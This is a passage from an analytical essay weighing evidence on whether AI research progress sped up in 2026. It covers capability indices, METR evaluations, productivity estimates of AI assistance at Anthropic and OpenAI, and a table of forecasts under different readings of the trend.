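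Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the ECI's rate of about 15 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress that does not show up in pretraining loss. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A steeper fall in loss is therefore good evidence about pretraining but much weaker evidence about overall capability.

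METR's own index has limits too. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest capability evaluations, including time horizons, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These evaluations cover only public models, whereas the evidence against a pure jump at Anthropic comes from internal ones. The lack of a break in METR's index therefore counts more against an industry-wide speed-up in early 2026 than against one inside Anthropic. The researchers also warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so a modest break could go unnoticed.

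Counting discoveries is a way to check for a speed-up without benchmarks. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public time series of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. These series don't require joining easy tests to hard ones, but they depend on effort as well as ability. If a developer sets one model to work on thousands of old problems, discoveries can surge for a month even though models are improving no faster than before. A jump or kink in the counts therefore shows something about research progress only if the analyst also knows how much computing power was used in the search.

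### Evidence from the inputs to research

Input data can test whether AI assistance was large enough, and early enough, to explain a faster pace. In the spring of 2026, AI assistance probably did not meet that test. Anthropic's researchers thought that Mythos made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated 1.6 times, which Todd converts into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's first two steps give nearly the same answer. Methods would improve 1.26 times as fast, which is the square root of 1.6. If methods and compute had contributed equally to progress, half of that extra 26 percent would carry over, making overall progress 1.13 times as fast. If methods had contributed twice as much as compute, the figure would be 1.18 times.

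Other estimates are higher. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. By the same arithmetic, doubling output would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's figure is a minimum for an earlier period, so it neither contradicts nor establishes METR's estimate for October.

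OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with a large speed-up. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI roughly tenfold after July and produced far more code, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that these data should weaken confidence in METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. The data bear most directly on Davidson's second link, because the extra labour seems not to have produced many more experiments. However, the experiments may have become better, or computing power may have limited their number, and a count of experiments would not reveal either.

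An AI system can't speed up work done before researchers had access to it, and dprkay expects a further delay while they learn to use it and train the next model. METR's comparison starts in October 2025, half a year before Mythos came out, so Mythos cannot have started the acceleration. Earlier models or something else could have. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report named hiring as the largest or one of the two largest factors.

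### What the next year can show

The three readings of AECI give different forecasts. dprkay puts the current trend at about 29 points a year, and dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15. The compounding forecast assumes that every further 29 points doubles the pace, roughly as the last year's gain may have done. AECI points work like logarithms, so this produces the hyperbola described in the second section. The table shows the forecast gains in points, counted from today.

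| Months from now | Old pace returns after a jump | Kink | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| 9 | 11 | 22 | 31 |
| 12 | 15 | 29 | 49 |

The compounding curve reaches infinity after about 17 months, so it must fail before then. A year of data could already distinguish it from a kink, but six months probably could not. If the pace stays constant after the kink, METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 allows a gain of 10 to 23 points in six months, which includes the compounding forecast of 18. Over a year it allows 20 to 46 points, just below the compounding forecast of 49.

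These slopes alone are not enough to identify a cause. A kink could reflect reinforcement learning or a one-time speed-up from AI assistance, so the other kinds of evidence are still necessary.

| Reading | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A jump with Mythos | Later models keep pulling away from the old trend |
| A kink, as reasoning methods reached Anthropic late | OpenAI, which had its break in 2024, speeds up a second time on the ECI |
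| AI assistance raised the pace | Developers whose researchers use equally good AI just as heavily do not speed up |
| Compounding acceleration | AECI gains stay constant for a year while researchers get better AI |
| A backlog in OpenAI's pretraining | Loss keeps falling by about 0.156 a year long after the delayed work is in use |
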